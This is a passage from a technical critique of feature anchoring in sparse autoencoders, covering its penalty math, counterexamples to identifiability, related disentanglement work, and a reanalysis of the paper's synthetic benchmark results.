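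which is zero only at $s=1$. Doubling the row and halving the column costs $1.25\lambda$, and so does the reverse. An L1 penalty can therefore no longer shrink an anchored latent at no cost by lengthening its decoder column.

The anchoring penalty also depends on the order of the latents. If two latents with perpendicular anchors swap places, each of their four vectors is at a squared distance of 2 from its target, for a total penalty of $8\lambda$. Researchers therefore know before training which latent should represent which concept. In an ordinary SAE, they have to work this out after training from the inputs that activate each latent.

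### A soft constraint

Anchored latents can still move. When training settles with a stable firing pattern, the pull of the anchor balances the gradient of the ordinary loss:

$$r_i-p_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}.$$

A row therefore stops exactly on its anchor only if the ordinary loss does not pull it away. Raising $\lambda$ brings the row closer, and freezing the weights at the anchor corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$. If the anchors are estimates, letting the rows move is useful because training can correct a slightly wrong direction. A large distance remaining after training suggests that the anchor does not fit the data.

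However, the encoder half of the penalty can penalize correct encoder weights. In the French contract example, the anchor would be (1, 0), but the encoder row that measures French correctly is (1, −0.75), so the penalty adds $0.56\lambda$ to the loss for the correct row.

For example, suppose French and legal language each appear alone at strength 1, both have a weight of 1 in the loss, and all the other weights keep their correct values. At $\lambda=0.1$, the best French row is about (0.96, −0.62), and the French latent fires at 0.08 on purely legal text. At $\lambda=1$, the best row is about (0.90, −0.26), and the false activation rises to 0.33.

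These numbers depend on how common the concepts are. If each appears on only 1% of inputs, its weight in the loss falls to 0.01, while the penalty still applies in full at every step. Even at $\lambda=0.1$, the French latent then fires at 0.55 on legal text, close to the 0.6 it would reach with no tilt.

Features in the paper's synthetic benchmark also appear on 1% of inputs by default. If their typical strength is near 1, a setting of 0.1 is much closer to a hard constraint than it looks. The harm should be smaller than in the French example, because no two benchmark features have an inner product above 0.1.

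The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, the squared reconstruction error would grow a hundredfold, while the anchors would still have length one. A value that works for one network may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another.

In their two main settings, Tang and colleagues anchored fewer than 1% of the latents. On image embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions, they used 30 anchors and $\lambda=1.0$ in SAEs with 16,384 latents. In the synthetic test that varied the number of true features, they used 100 anchors and $\lambda=0.1$ with 16,000 latents. In their ablations, they varied the number of features, the overlap between features, how often features appear and the TopK budget. They did not vary $\lambda$ or the number of anchors at a fixed number of features, so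 the paper has little evidence for how to choose either.

### Where the anchors come from

In synthetic data, the researcher already knows the true directions. Tang and colleagues pick $k$ of them at random and use each as both halves of an anchor. This is the cleanest test of the method because the anchors contain no error, but it isn't possible in real networks, where the true directions are unknown.

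For real networks they use labelled examples. They run the network on every example in a class, average the activations and divide the average by its length:

$$p_c=\frac{\bar{x}_c}{\|\bar{x}_c\|}, \qquad \bar{x}_c = \text{the mean activation over class } c.$$

For CLIP, the classes come from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories such as parrot species and household objects. A class mean only approximates a true feature, because it also contains whatever else the class's images have in common. Tang and colleagues list the availability of anchors among the method's limitations and expect the anchors' quality and coverage to affect performance considerably. They leave finding anchors automatically to future work.

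The method for computing class means provides only an input-side anchor, which is enough for an SAE, but a transcoder also needs an output-side anchor. The natural choice is the network component's mean output over the same labelled examples, though scaling both means to length one can cause problems.

Suppose a class has a mean input of length 10 and a mean output of length 4. An encoder row of length one turns the mean input into an activation of 10, and a decoder column of length one then produces an output of length 10, which is 2.5 times as long as the mean output. Giving the output anchor a length of 0.4 would fix this. The paper's theory doesn't have this problem because it assumes that every feature has length one and the same strength on both sides.

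A crosscoder usually takes the same long vector as input and output, so one anchor can serve for both the encoder and the decoder. But the researcher has to record every source on the same labelled examples and join the means before normalising. If two means are each scaled to length one and then joined, the anchor $v$ has a squared length of 2, and an SAE-style latent with $v$ as both encoder row and decoder column reconstructs $v$ as $2v$. Normalising after joining avoids this error and preserves the relative sizes of the means.

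### The procedure

If a network's true features are unknown, a full run would have these six steps. The first four follow the paper's method, and the last two are checks implied by its reasoning.

1. Choose $k$ concepts and collect labelled inputs for each, setting some aside for testing.
2. Record the network's activations on these inputs, average them by concept and normalise the averages. For a transcoder, do the same for the target outputs and check the relative lengths.
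3. Create the SAE as usual and assign one anchor to each of the first $k$ latents.
4. Choose $\lambda$ and train on the ordinary data with the combined loss. This data needs no labels, because the labels are only for making the anchors.
5. Check the anchored latents. Measure how far each has moved from its anchor, and see whether it fires on the test examples of its concept and stays silent on others.
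6. Check the free latents against those of an SAE trained in the same way without anchors. In synthetic data, compute the recovery rate only over features that did not serve as anchors. In a real network, compare the number of dead latents and test whether the free latents detect labelled concepts that had no anchor.

The sixth step matters most for judging the method, because the penalty directly pulls the anchored latents toward known answers. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the whole dictionary has improved.

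### A worked example

In the stuck two-feature SAE from the previous section, latent 1 has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½), latent 2 is dead, and the reconstruction loss is 1. Anchoring latent 1 to the first feature, $e_1=(1,0)$, adds a penalty of $1.5\lambda$, because the squared distance from the anchor is 1 for the encoder row and ½ for the decoder column.

The penalty's gradient is $2\lambda(0, 1)$ for the row and $2\lambda(-½, ½)$ for the column, so the SAE is no longer at a partial minimum, and changing either matrix alone lowers the total loss. Part of the improvement comes from rescaling both vectors to (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the penalty to $1.17\lambda$ without changing the output. The rest comes from turning latent 1 toward $e_1$ along the flat valley, where the reconstruction loss is constant.

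| Angle between latent 1 and $e_1$ | Error on $e_1$ | Error on $e_2$ | Reconstruction loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | $1.17\lambda$ |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | $0.54\lambda$ |
| 15° | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1 | $0.14\lambda$ |
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There is no barrier on the way, so even a small $\lambda$ moves the latent, though slowly. At the end, latent 1 represents $e_1$ perfectly and the recovery rate has risen from 0% to 50%, but the overall reconstruction is no better. Latent 2 still has an encoder row of zeros, so it never fires and receives no gradient, and the SAE cannot represent $e_2$.

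This outcome depends on latent 2 not responding to $e_2$ at all. If it responded even faintly, it would fill the single available place once latent 1's response to $e_2$ became weaker than its own, and ordinary training could then strengthen it. Anchoring can therefore remove the competition that keeps a dead latent inactive, but it gives a free latent no signal of its own.

If latent 2 is anchored to $e_2$ instead, the penalty pulls its row and column toward $e_2$ even when it doesn't fire. If latent 1's row is (0.71, 0.71), latent 2 fires on $e_2$ in place of latent 1 as soon as its own row is longer than 0.71. Latent 1 can then rotate toward $e_1$, and the loss can fall to zero. But if latent 1's row is still (1, 1), it responds to $e_2$ at strength 1, and the anchor pulls latent 2 up to that strength but never above it. Two settings of latent 1 that give identical reconstructions can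 therefore lead to different results.

Resetting a dead latent requires no knowledge of the features, and here it would give latent 2 the missing $e_2$. But resets cannot help with the rotated dictionary from the previous section, which has neither dead latents nor errors. An anchor still biases training toward one rotation over another.

### The Llama experiment

The Llama experiment in the previous section compared training with and without resets. Tang and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each SAE had 32 latents for every dimension of the activations. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 4,096 token activations each, or about 123 million in total.

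Neither run used anchors, so the lower loss after resets provides no evidence about how anchoring would work in a language model.

A direct comparison of anchoring and resets would need four runs: one standard, one with anchors, one with resets and one with both. It would also need a measure of success other than the loss, since in the two-feature example anchoring recovers a feature without changing the reconstruction loss.

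## Does fixing some features force the others into place?

Fixing some features does not, in general, force the others into place. An SAE can match every anchor exactly and reconstruct every input perfectly even if none of its latents corresponds to any of the remaining features. Under extra conditions, such as a sparsity penalty or a dictionary with no spare latents, anchors can also help the SAE learn the remaining features, but Tang and colleagues have no proof that this happens in general.

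### The claim and the theorems

Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that feature anchoring "restores SDL identifiability". SDL (sparse dictionary learning) is their collective term for SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. This is a strong claim because it means no wrong dictionary scores as well as the true one once the anchors are in place.

The paper's theorems all concern the loss without anchors. Tang and colleagues then propose anchoring as a remedy motivated by the theory, arguing that it reduces the degrees of freedom and steers training away from spurious minima. Their online walkthrough makes much the same argument and adds no proof.

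The claim is right in a weaker sense, because the penalty rules out some otherwise equally good solutions, namely those whose first $k$ latents are not on their anchors. But it removes few degrees of freedom. In the synthetic benchmark, each of the 16,000 latents has 768 encoder weights and 768 decoder weights, about 24.6 million in all, and a hundred anchors fix 0.6% of them. Reconstructing each of the 1,000 features on its own imposes 768,000 equations in total, so the free weights still outnumber the equations by more than 30 to one.

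Such a count can't settle the matter, since the equations are not linear. An explicit counterexample can.

### Perfect anchors, wrong features

Take $n$ perpendicular features $f_1, \dots, f_n$ of length one, and let the first $k$ latents have encoder rows and decoder columns exactly on $f_1, \dots, f_k$. The other features span a space of $n-k$ dimensions. Choose a different set of perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{n-k}$ in that space, and give each one two free ReLU latents, pointing along $u_j$ and $-u_j$. This is the rotated frame from earlier, confined to the part of the space that has no anchors. For an input with feature strengths $a_i$, the output is

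$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i f_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n-k} (u_j\cdot x)\,u_j = x.$$

With $n=3$ and $k=1$, the anchored latent points along $e_1 = (1,0,0)$, and the four free latents point along

$$\pm(0,\ 0.71,\ 0.71) \quad\text{and}\quad \pm(0,\ 0.71,\ -0.71).$$

On the input (2, 3, 1), the anchored latent fires at 2. One free latent from each pair also fires, at 2.83 and 1.41, contributing (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, −1). Adding these to the anchored latent's output reconstructs the input exactly. But no free latent has a similarity above 0.71 with $e_2$ or $e_3$, so the recovery rate on the unanchored features is 0% at a threshold of 0.9.

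The reconstruction loss and the anchor penalty are both zero, so this SAE is a global minimum for every value of $\lambda$. Freezing the anchored weights would not change this. More data would not change it either, because the reconstruction is exact for every combination of features.

Fixing some features does not force the others into place even when features overlap. A free latent with encoder row $f_i$ and decoder column $-f_i$ cancels the anchored latent for $f_i$, and a rotated frame can then rebuild the whole space. This solution has zero loss, although it is an absurd description of a network. For the benchmark's 768 dimensions and 100 anchors, it uses 1,636 of the 15,900 free latents.

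A sparsity limit would rule out that dictionary, since about half of its frame latents fire on every input. In the three-feature example, however, the anchor doesn't affect which dictionary has the lower L1 total, because the anchored latent adds the same amount under the true dictionary and the rotated one. As before, the rotated dictionary has the lower total if $e_2$ and $e_3$ occur together often enough.

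A TopK budget can also be too loose to rule out wrong dictionaries. Suppose the benchmark's 1,000 features were perpendicular and 100 of them were anchored. A wrong dictionary could group the other 900 into 450 pairs and rotate each pair by 45 degrees. It would then need two latents instead of one to represent a feature that appears without its partner. An average input has about one anchored feature and nine unanchored ones, so it would need about 19 latents, and roughly 98% of inputs would fit within a budget of 32. The true dictionary would have a lower reconstruction loss only because of the other 2%.

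### What features reveal by appearing together

The rotated frame has both the wrong decoder and the wrong encoder. A simpler example has only two latents and a perfect decoder. The first latent is anchored to $e_1 = (1,0)$, and the free latent has encoder row $(-t, 1)$ and decoder column $e_2 = (0,1)$, with $t$ between 0 and 1.

When $e_1$ appears alone, the free latent's input is $-t$, which ReLU sets to zero. When $e_2$ appears alone, the free latent fires at 1. Both reconstructions are perfect for every $t$. But when the two features appear together at strength 1, the free latent fires at only $1-t$, and the squared error is $t^2$.

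| $t$ | Similarity of the free encoder row to $e_2$ | Error on either feature alone | Error on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The loss that Tang and colleagues analyze covers one feature at a time, so it is the same for all these rows, with or without the anchor. Under the full loss, if the features appear together on a share $q$ of inputs, the expected error is $qt^2$, which is zero only when $t=0$. Co-activation therefore provides information about the encoder that the approximation leaves out. Tang and colleagues list an analysis of co-activation as future work.

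The data contain little information about any single pair of features. In the benchmark's default setting, two given features appear together in one of every 10,000 inputs, or about ten of the 100,000 samples. But each feature can appear with any of 999 others, and most inputs contain several features.

Whether SAEs with different values of $t$ count as different solutions also depends on how "different" is defined. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* compares two trained SAEs by their decoders and the values of their latents on actual data. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ never appeared together, every SAE in the table would count as the same solution by that definition. The benchmark's recovery rate would still distinguish them because it uses encoder rows.

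### Where an anchor can help

Anchors constrain the other features if the SAE has no spare latents. Suppose an SAE has two latents for two perpendicular features and must reconstruct every combination of them. Without an anchor, encoder rows such as (1, ½) and (½, 1) work perfectly with a matching decoder, and so do infinitely many others. If the first latent's encoder row and decoder column are fixed at $e_1$, the second latent has to add exactly the $e_2$ part of every input. Its row and column must then both point along $e_2$, so a single anchor is enough to restore identifiability in this case.

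The result weakens as the number of features grows. With $n$ perpendicular features and exactly $n$ ReLU latents, the anchors stop the free latents from responding to anchored features or adding anything along them. This determines the remaining latent if only one feature is unanchored, but if two or more are unanchored, their latents can still mix those features, as (1, ½) and (½, 1) do.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a uniqueness result that needs no anchors. They assume that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, that no two features have a positive inner product, and that features are so rare that they almost never co-occur. The true dictionary is then the only minimum of the reconstruction loss, provided the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. With spare latents, they prove only that the true dictionary is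 one of the minima. The three-feature counterexample meets all their other assumptions, so it is another minimum. The benchmark SAEs have 16 latents per feature, so the uniqueness result does not cover them.

An anchor can also help when there are spare latents. In the earlier border collie example, a collie activates a general dog direction $p$ and a perpendicular collie direction $c$, each at strength 1. An L1 penalty wrongly favors a single latent along $p+c$.

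If one ReLU latent is anchored to the dog direction $p$, it fires on every dog, including collies. To reconstruct a collie, the free latents then have to add only the collie direction $c$. If their decoder columns have length one, the lowest total activation that can do this is 1, and only latents that point along $c$ reach it. A latent along $p+c$ would add the dog direction a second time. Among dictionaries that reconstruct exactly, the L1 penalty therefore selects the true collie direction. The penalty would choose $p+c$ if there were no anchor, and spare latents could combine several wrong directions to produce $c$ if there were no penalty.

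Anchoring does not fully determine the free encoder row. In terms of $p$ and $c$, it can be any $(-t,\ 1+t)$ with $t \ge 0$, because no input contains $c$ without $p$. Anchoring also fails to remove absorption if only one latent may fire. A latent along $p+c$ then fires at 1.41 on a collie and displaces the anchored latent, which fires at 1, yet the reconstruction is perfect and the anchor penalty is zero. Allowing two latents to fire prevents this, because both would fire and the output would overshoot.

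A wrong anchor can push a free latent in the wrong direction by the same mechanism. The average activation over photographs of collies points along $p+c$, not $c$. A ReLU latent anchored there also fires at 0.71 on other dogs, and outputs (½, ½) where the correct output is (1, 0). A free latent must supply the remaining (½, −½), so it points along $p-c$, which is not a feature.

The argument that anchoring some features helps a large SAE learn the others generalises from cases like the first collie example. Anchored latents account for their share of each input, so the remaining error no longer contains those features. That error drives the updates to the free latents, so they are less likely to duplicate an anchored feature and can learn others instead. A sparsity limit then rules out many of the wrong dictionaries that the anchors still allow.

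The benefit may be small. With 100 of 1,000 benchmark features anchored, about one of the ten features active on an average input is anchored, and the free latents must still represent the other nine. The free encoder rows also still read the whole activation, including the part that the anchored latents account for. In the earlier example with overlapping concepts, anchoring French would not by itself stop a latent along the legal direction from firing at 0.6 on French text.

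Direct calculation proves the small cases above, assuming exact anchors and perfect optimization. The same mechanisms may also matter in a large SAE with overlapping features, a finite $\lambda$ and ordinary gradient descent, but this is a conjecture. Even if anchors do not make the best solution unique, they might help by moving the SAE's parameters toward a better region early in training. No theorem in the paper covers this.

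### Knowing the directions is not enough

Even if every feature were anchored, an SAE could not always identify which features are present. Cui and colleagues give an example with two features that point in opposite directions. At strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, they partly cancel and leave an activation of 0.2, so an SAE with the true directions assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0. Actual strengths of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so no SAE could tell the two cases apart from the activation alone.

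*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* shows more generally that, for some dictionaries, given any continuous sparse encoder, there is another that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. The latents' values become nearly unique if the decoder roughly preserves length on the combinations of latents that occur in the data, and if those combinations are varied enough. One requirement is that, for each latent, some pair of inputs shares that latent and no other. The collie direction fails this requirement because any two collies also share the dog direction.

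### The same question in disentanglement research

Researchers studying disentangled representations met this problem years before SAEs became popular. They assume that a few factors, such as an object's shape, size and color, generate each image, and they want each latent variable in a model to track one factor. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) used weak labels that show only which attribute changed between two images. Reconstruction training could fail to separate the factors if the representation had too many dimensions, much as spare latents allow the rotated frame.

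Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. If the factors are independent and have a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix all of them without changing their joint distribution. For independent Gaussian factors of equal variance, a rotation does this. The original and mixed factors can generate the same distribution of images, so a method trained only on images cannot identify the true set.

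The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because strengths that are exactly zero on most inputs have no probability density. Sparsity is itself the kind of assumption the theorem requires, and the classical dictionary results described earlier depend on it.

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

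A follow-up by Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how much a little supervision helps. They trained over 52,000 models on four data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples. They either used the labels only to select the best of many unsupervised models, or also trained on them by adding a loss term that pulled each latent variable toward its labelled factor. With 100 examples, training on the labels did better in 70.5% of the comparisons.

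These results may not carry over to anchoring, because Locatello and colleagues normally labelled every factor on a few examples, whereas anchoring supplies information about a few features and none about the rest. They describe separating only some factors from the others as a different problem. Their closest test to this used labels for just two randomly chosen factors. Training on those labels beat selection in 50.0% of comparisons with 100 examples and in 62.6% with 1,000.

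One baseline for anchoring, based on the selection approach, would be to train several SAEs without anchors and keep the one whose latents best match the known directions. If its other latents were as good as those of an anchored SAE, the anchoring penalty would have added little beyond a way to choose among runs.

Later in 2019, Shu, Chen and colleagues analyzed the partial case theoretically in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. They split disentanglement into two properties. A latent variable for size is consistent if the object's size never changes while that variable stays fixed. It is restricted if changing it alters nothing except size. They prove that labels for size guarantee consistency, assuming the model matches the distribution of the labelled data exactly. The labels do not guarantee restriction, so the size variable might also affect color.

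An exact anchor fixes both the encoder row and the decoder column, so it resembles having both properties for the anchored features. Even then, the rules that Shu and colleagues derive would separate the remaining factors from the anchored ones only as a group. Separating the remaining factors from one another requires a guarantee for each factor. The rotated frame with $n=3$ and $k=1$ has the same structure, because $e_1$ is separate from the other two features but those two are still mixed with each other.

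Shu and colleagues' models did better than the guarantee. Across 864 models, each trained to achieve one property for a single factor, the two properties were strongly correlated. They attribute this to the models' built-in biases rather than the labels, but leave the reason for the correlation open. Anchored SAEs could likewise recover more features than any theorem guarantees, but an experiment would then have to separate the effect of the anchors from the effects of the architecture and the sparsity limit.

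Researchers could test how anchors affect the other features without knowing the true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* evaluates identifiability by checking whether independent training runs produce the same dictionary and latent values. To apply this to anchoring, researchers could train several SAEs with the same anchors but different random seeds, then compare the unanchored latents. If these differed substantially between runs, the anchors would not have forced them into place. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because every run could learn the same wrong features.

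## What happened in tests where the true features were known?

On synthetic data, anchoring raised the recovery rate by a few percentage points in SAEs that cap the number of active latents, but made no real difference when the cap was tight. Tang and colleagues also report far larger gains, including one from 0% to 100%, but that result comes from a table whose two columns contradict each other.

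### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues build their test data, the Linear Representation Bench, to satisfy their assumptions exactly. They draw 1,000 random feature directions in 768 dimensions and scale each to length one. They then use gradient descent to push apart the directions that overlap most, until no two have an inner product above 0.1. The limit applies only to positive inner products, so it allows two features to point in nearly opposite directions.

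Each feature has a 1% chance of being active in a sample, independently of the others. An active feature's strength is a fixed minimum plus a random draw from an exponential distribution. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The standard dataset contains 100,000 samples, so each feature appears about 1,000 times. The SAEs have 16,000 latents, or 16 for every feature.

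This test is easier than one on a language model. Every feature is a straight direction, no feature depends on another, and there are only 1.3 features per dimension. But an average sample contains about ten active features, while the theory covers the case of one.

### The main comparison

The table shows the recovery rate and the mean best-match similarity for five SAE variants at the default setting.

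| SAE | Recovery without anchors | Recovery with anchors | Mean similarity without | Mean similarity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.90% | 87.63% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.80% | 89.38% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.70% | 87.32% | 0.982 | 0.985 |

The choice of activation function affects recovery far more than anchoring does. Switching from ReLU to TopK raises recovery by 85 points, while anchoring raises it by 2.7 to 4.6 points for the three methods that already work and does not improve the two that don't.

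The ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing about the true features. If its 16,000 encoder rows pointed in random directions, the best match for a typical feature would still be about 0.15, because there are so many rows. The trained SAE scored 0.205. In the 30 January 2026 version of the paper, Tang and colleagues also reported the L0 values, which explain much of this result. The ReLU SAE used 2,787 latents to describe an input of 768 numbers that contained about ten features, while the TopK SAE used 54.

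Such an SAE isn't sparse in any useful sense. Tang and colleagues take the failure of ReLU and JumpReLU as support for their theory that many solutions reconstruct well without the true features. The failure fits that theory, but it is weak evidence about how a properly tuned ReLU SAE would perform. The first thing to try in tuning one would be a stronger sparsity penalty.

With TopK, most of the features counted as missed are near misses. The mean similarity is 0.983, so the missed 15% must average at least about 0.89, even if every recovered feature has a perfect similarity of 1. The gain from 84.90% to 87.63% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the anchored SAE learned concepts that the ordinary one had not. Mean similarity rose by only 0.003, so the gain could come from encoder rows that moved from just below the threshold to just above it.

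### Did the free latents improve?

A higher recovery rate could come entirely from the anchored latents. Suppose an SAE misses 15% of 1,000 features, and a researcher anchors 100 of the 1,000 at random. About 15 of those 100 would otherwise have been missed, so placing latents on them raises the recovery rate by 1.5 percentage points even if no free latent changes.

In the main table, Tang and colleagues probably avoided this problem by training with 30 anchors and leaving those features out of the anchored score. Without anchors, the three working methods recovered 849, 848 and 837 of 1,000 features. The anchored scores cannot be shares of 1,000 features, because 87.63% would be 876.3 features. They match 850, 867 and 847 out of 970. Among round numbers of anchors from 10 to 100, only 30 fits all three scores, and Tang and colleagues also used 30 anchors on CLIP.

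This would make the main table the paper's best evidence that anchors help the SAE recover other features. At the unanchored rate, the TopK SAE would have recovered about 824 of the 970 remaining features, and it recovered 26 more. BatchTopK recovered 44 more than expected and Matryoshka 35 more, or roughly one extra feature per anchor.

The inference isn't certain, because Tang and colleagues report the same scores in their sparsity ablation, where the caption gives 100 anchors. If they had used 100 anchors and excluded them from scoring, the scores would be shares of 900 features, but none of the three is a possible share of 900. So either they didn't use 100 anchors or they didn't exclude the anchors from scoring.

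### How large is the noise?

Tang and colleagues report neither repeated runs with different random seeds nor error bars, so it is hard to know whether a gain of three points exceeds ordinary variation. One of their ablations contains something close to a repeated experiment. They varied the limit on interference between features and found the following recovery rates before and after anchoring.

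| Largest inner product allowed | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.3% → 87.3% | 86.1% → 87.5% | 83.8% → 85.8% |
| 0.1 | 84.9% → 87.6% | 84.8% → 89.4% | 83.7% → 87.3% |
| 0.2 | 85.2% → 86.8% | 84.7% → 90.7% | 84.7% → 87.6% |
| 0.5 | 84.2% → 88.2% | 83.7% → 89.6% | 83.9% → 86.4% |

Random directions in 768 dimensions are close to perpendicular. Among 1,000 of them, the largest inner product is typically about 0.17, and more than 99% of random draws would satisfy the limit of 0.2, and therefore also 0.5, without any adjustment. Since the procedure stops as soon as the limit holds, the last two rows should describe the same kind of data, even though they are labeled moderate and high interference.

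The differences between those two rows, which range from 0.8 to 1.4 points, are therefore a rough measure of noise. The gains from anchoring in the same rows are all larger, ranging from 1.6 to 6.0 points. Anchoring improved the result in all twelve comparisons in the table, by an average of 3.4 points. It probably has some real benefit, but a handful of runs is too few to determine how much.

It is less clear here than in the main table how much of that benefit went to unanchored features. If the caption is right that there were 100 anchors, the scores seem to include them, because one anchored score is 87.5%, and 87.5% of the 900 other features is not a whole number. About 1.5 points of each gain would then come automatically from the anchors, leaving an average of roughly two points from the unanchored features.

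The ablation supports only the conclusion that modest changes in overlap have no consistent effect on these methods. Tang and colleagues remark that performance is slightly worse at very low interference, and suggest that nearly perpendicular features are easy to recover without help, but most of the differences between rows of the table are within the noise. The largest differences are for BatchTopK, whose score without anchors was best at the lowest interference, while its score with anchors was worst there. The ablation can't show what happens at high interference, because none of its settings produced any.

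### A tighter budget

Tang and colleagues also varied the number of latents that TopK keeps active. The captions again give 1,000 features and 100 anchors.

| Active latents allowed | Recovery without anchors | Recovery with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| 128 | 86.7% | 88.0% |

With a budget of 32, ordinary TopK training recovered every feature, so anchors could not improve the result. At 64, the anchored SAE scored half a point lower, which is within the noise. At 128, it scored 1.3 points higher. The ordinary SAE missed 13.3% of features, and a random set of 100 anchors should contain about 13 of those. If the score includes the anchors, they would account for the whole gain, and the free latents might not have improved at all.

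Cutting the budget from 128 to 32 added 13.3 points, ten times as much as anchoring, and required no knowledge of any individual feature. Each sample has about ten features, so a budget of 128 leaves more than a hundred latents to spare, and a budget that loose allows wrong dictionaries. A budget of 32 is much tighter but still large enough for practically every sample.

Choosing a good budget, where possible, should therefore come before looking for anchors. This is easy on this benchmark because the researcher sets the number of active features. Nobody knows that number for a language model, and a budget that is too small also causes errors. Anchors might still help when the budget is badly chosen. Testing this would require comparing anchored and ordinary SAEs over a range of budgets, including some below ten, but the smallest budget in the table is three times the true number of active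 features.

The main table shows 84.9% for TopK at a reported L0 of 54, which is puzzling because budgets of 32 and 64 gave 100% and 93.9%. The budget may have been closer to 128, with many of the selected latents equal to zero, so they would not count toward L0.

### Which data were sparse?

Outside the disputed table, anchoring produced its largest gain with JumpReLU, raising recovery from 11.8% to 74.8%. This result comes from an ablation that varied how often features are active, with $S$ set to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. Tang and colleagues define $S$ as the probability that a feature is *inactive*. By that definition, 995 of the 1,000 features are active on an average input at $S = 0.005$. They describe this setting as a case of frequent co-activation and conclude that anchoring is especially valuable when the theory's sparsity assumption fails.

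The labels must be the other way round, because the scores at 0.01 match those in the main table, where each feature is inactive 99% of the time. So 0.01 is the probability that a feature is active, and the other two labels presumably give that probability too. The table below uses that reading. ReLU recovered nothing in any setting.

| Label | Active features per input | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
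|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 11.8% → 74.8% | 82.2% → 84.3% | 80.5% → 83.2% | 79.3% → 86.1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0% → 0% | 84.9% → 87.6% | 84.8% → 89.4% | 83.7% → 87.3% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0% → 0% | 98.8% → 98.4% | 95.6% → 96.2% | 99.7% → 99.7% |

The conclusion is then reversed. Anchoring gave its most dramatic improvement on the sparsest data, the setting closest to the theory, and had almost no effect on the densest. (Tang and colleagues also discuss a setting of 0.05, where they say performance drops for all methods, but the table has no rows for it.)

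The JumpReLU gain is also smaller than the recovery rate suggests. Mean similarity rose from 0.890 to 0.970. Before anchoring, the features that failed the threshold already had an average similarity of about 0.88, so a fairly small improvement moved 63% of all features past the threshold. A researcher reading the latents might see little difference between the two SAEs. Still, the 0.08 rise is many times larger than any that anchoring produced in the TopK family. It is also far more than the anchors could account for by themselves, since improving 100 anchors from 0.89 to 1 would raise the mean by only 0.011. If the result holds over several seeds, it is good evidence that anchoring helps the free latents too.

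Oddly, this help disappears when the number of active features rises from five to ten. JumpReLU's mean similarity without anchors drops from 0.890 to 0.237 between those settings, which looks more like a failure of training than a gradual loss of accuracy. A sparsity penalty that suits inputs with five features may be wrong for inputs with ten. If so, the experiment compares anchoring with a passably tuned alternative at five features and a badly tuned one at ten.

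For TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovery improves as the data become denser, which the sparsity budget may explain. If the budget stayed the same, as it normally would when a researcher varies only one factor, it was 20 times looser relative to the data at five active features than at 100. The pattern would then match the budget ablation, where recovery is nearly perfect when the SAE may use about as many latents as there are features present, and falls as the surplus grows. Anchoring helps more when fewer features are active, with average gains of 3.9 points at five active features, 3.6 at ten and 0.1 at 100. Anchors seem to help where a loose budget allows the SAE to learn a wrong dictionary, but even there they close only part of the gap in recovery.

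### The jump from 0% to 100%

In their most striking result, Tang and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on between 800 and 1,400 features in 768 dimensions. Without anchors, recovery was 0% throughout. With 100 anchors, it was 100% at 800 features and declined as the number of features increased. They conclude that anchoring an eighth of the features is enough to guide training toward the right solution, which would mean that the 100 known directions determined the 700 unknown ones.

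The mean similarities in the same table rule this out at the thresholds Tang and colleagues say they use. The fourth column of the table below gives the highest recovery rate each mean allows at a threshold of 0.9. The last column shows what the mean would have been if the anchored features had reached a similarity of 1 and all the others had stayed as they were without anchors.

| Features | Mean similarity, without → with anchors | Reported recovery with anchors | Highest possible recovery | Mean if only the anchors improved |
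|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.361 → 0.436 | 100.00% | 48% | 0.441 |
| 900 | 0.298 → 0.345 | 98.89% | 38% | 0.376 |
| 1,000 | 0.254 → 0.292 | 85.50% | 32% | 0.329 |
| 1,100 | 0.223 → 0.258 | 58.09% | 29% | 0.294 |
| 1,200 | 0.203 → 0.233 | 30.58% | 26% | 0.269 |
| 1,300 | 0.192 → 0.216 | 15.23% | 24% | 0.254 |
| 1,400 | 0.181 → 0.207 | 8.57% | 23% | 0.240 |

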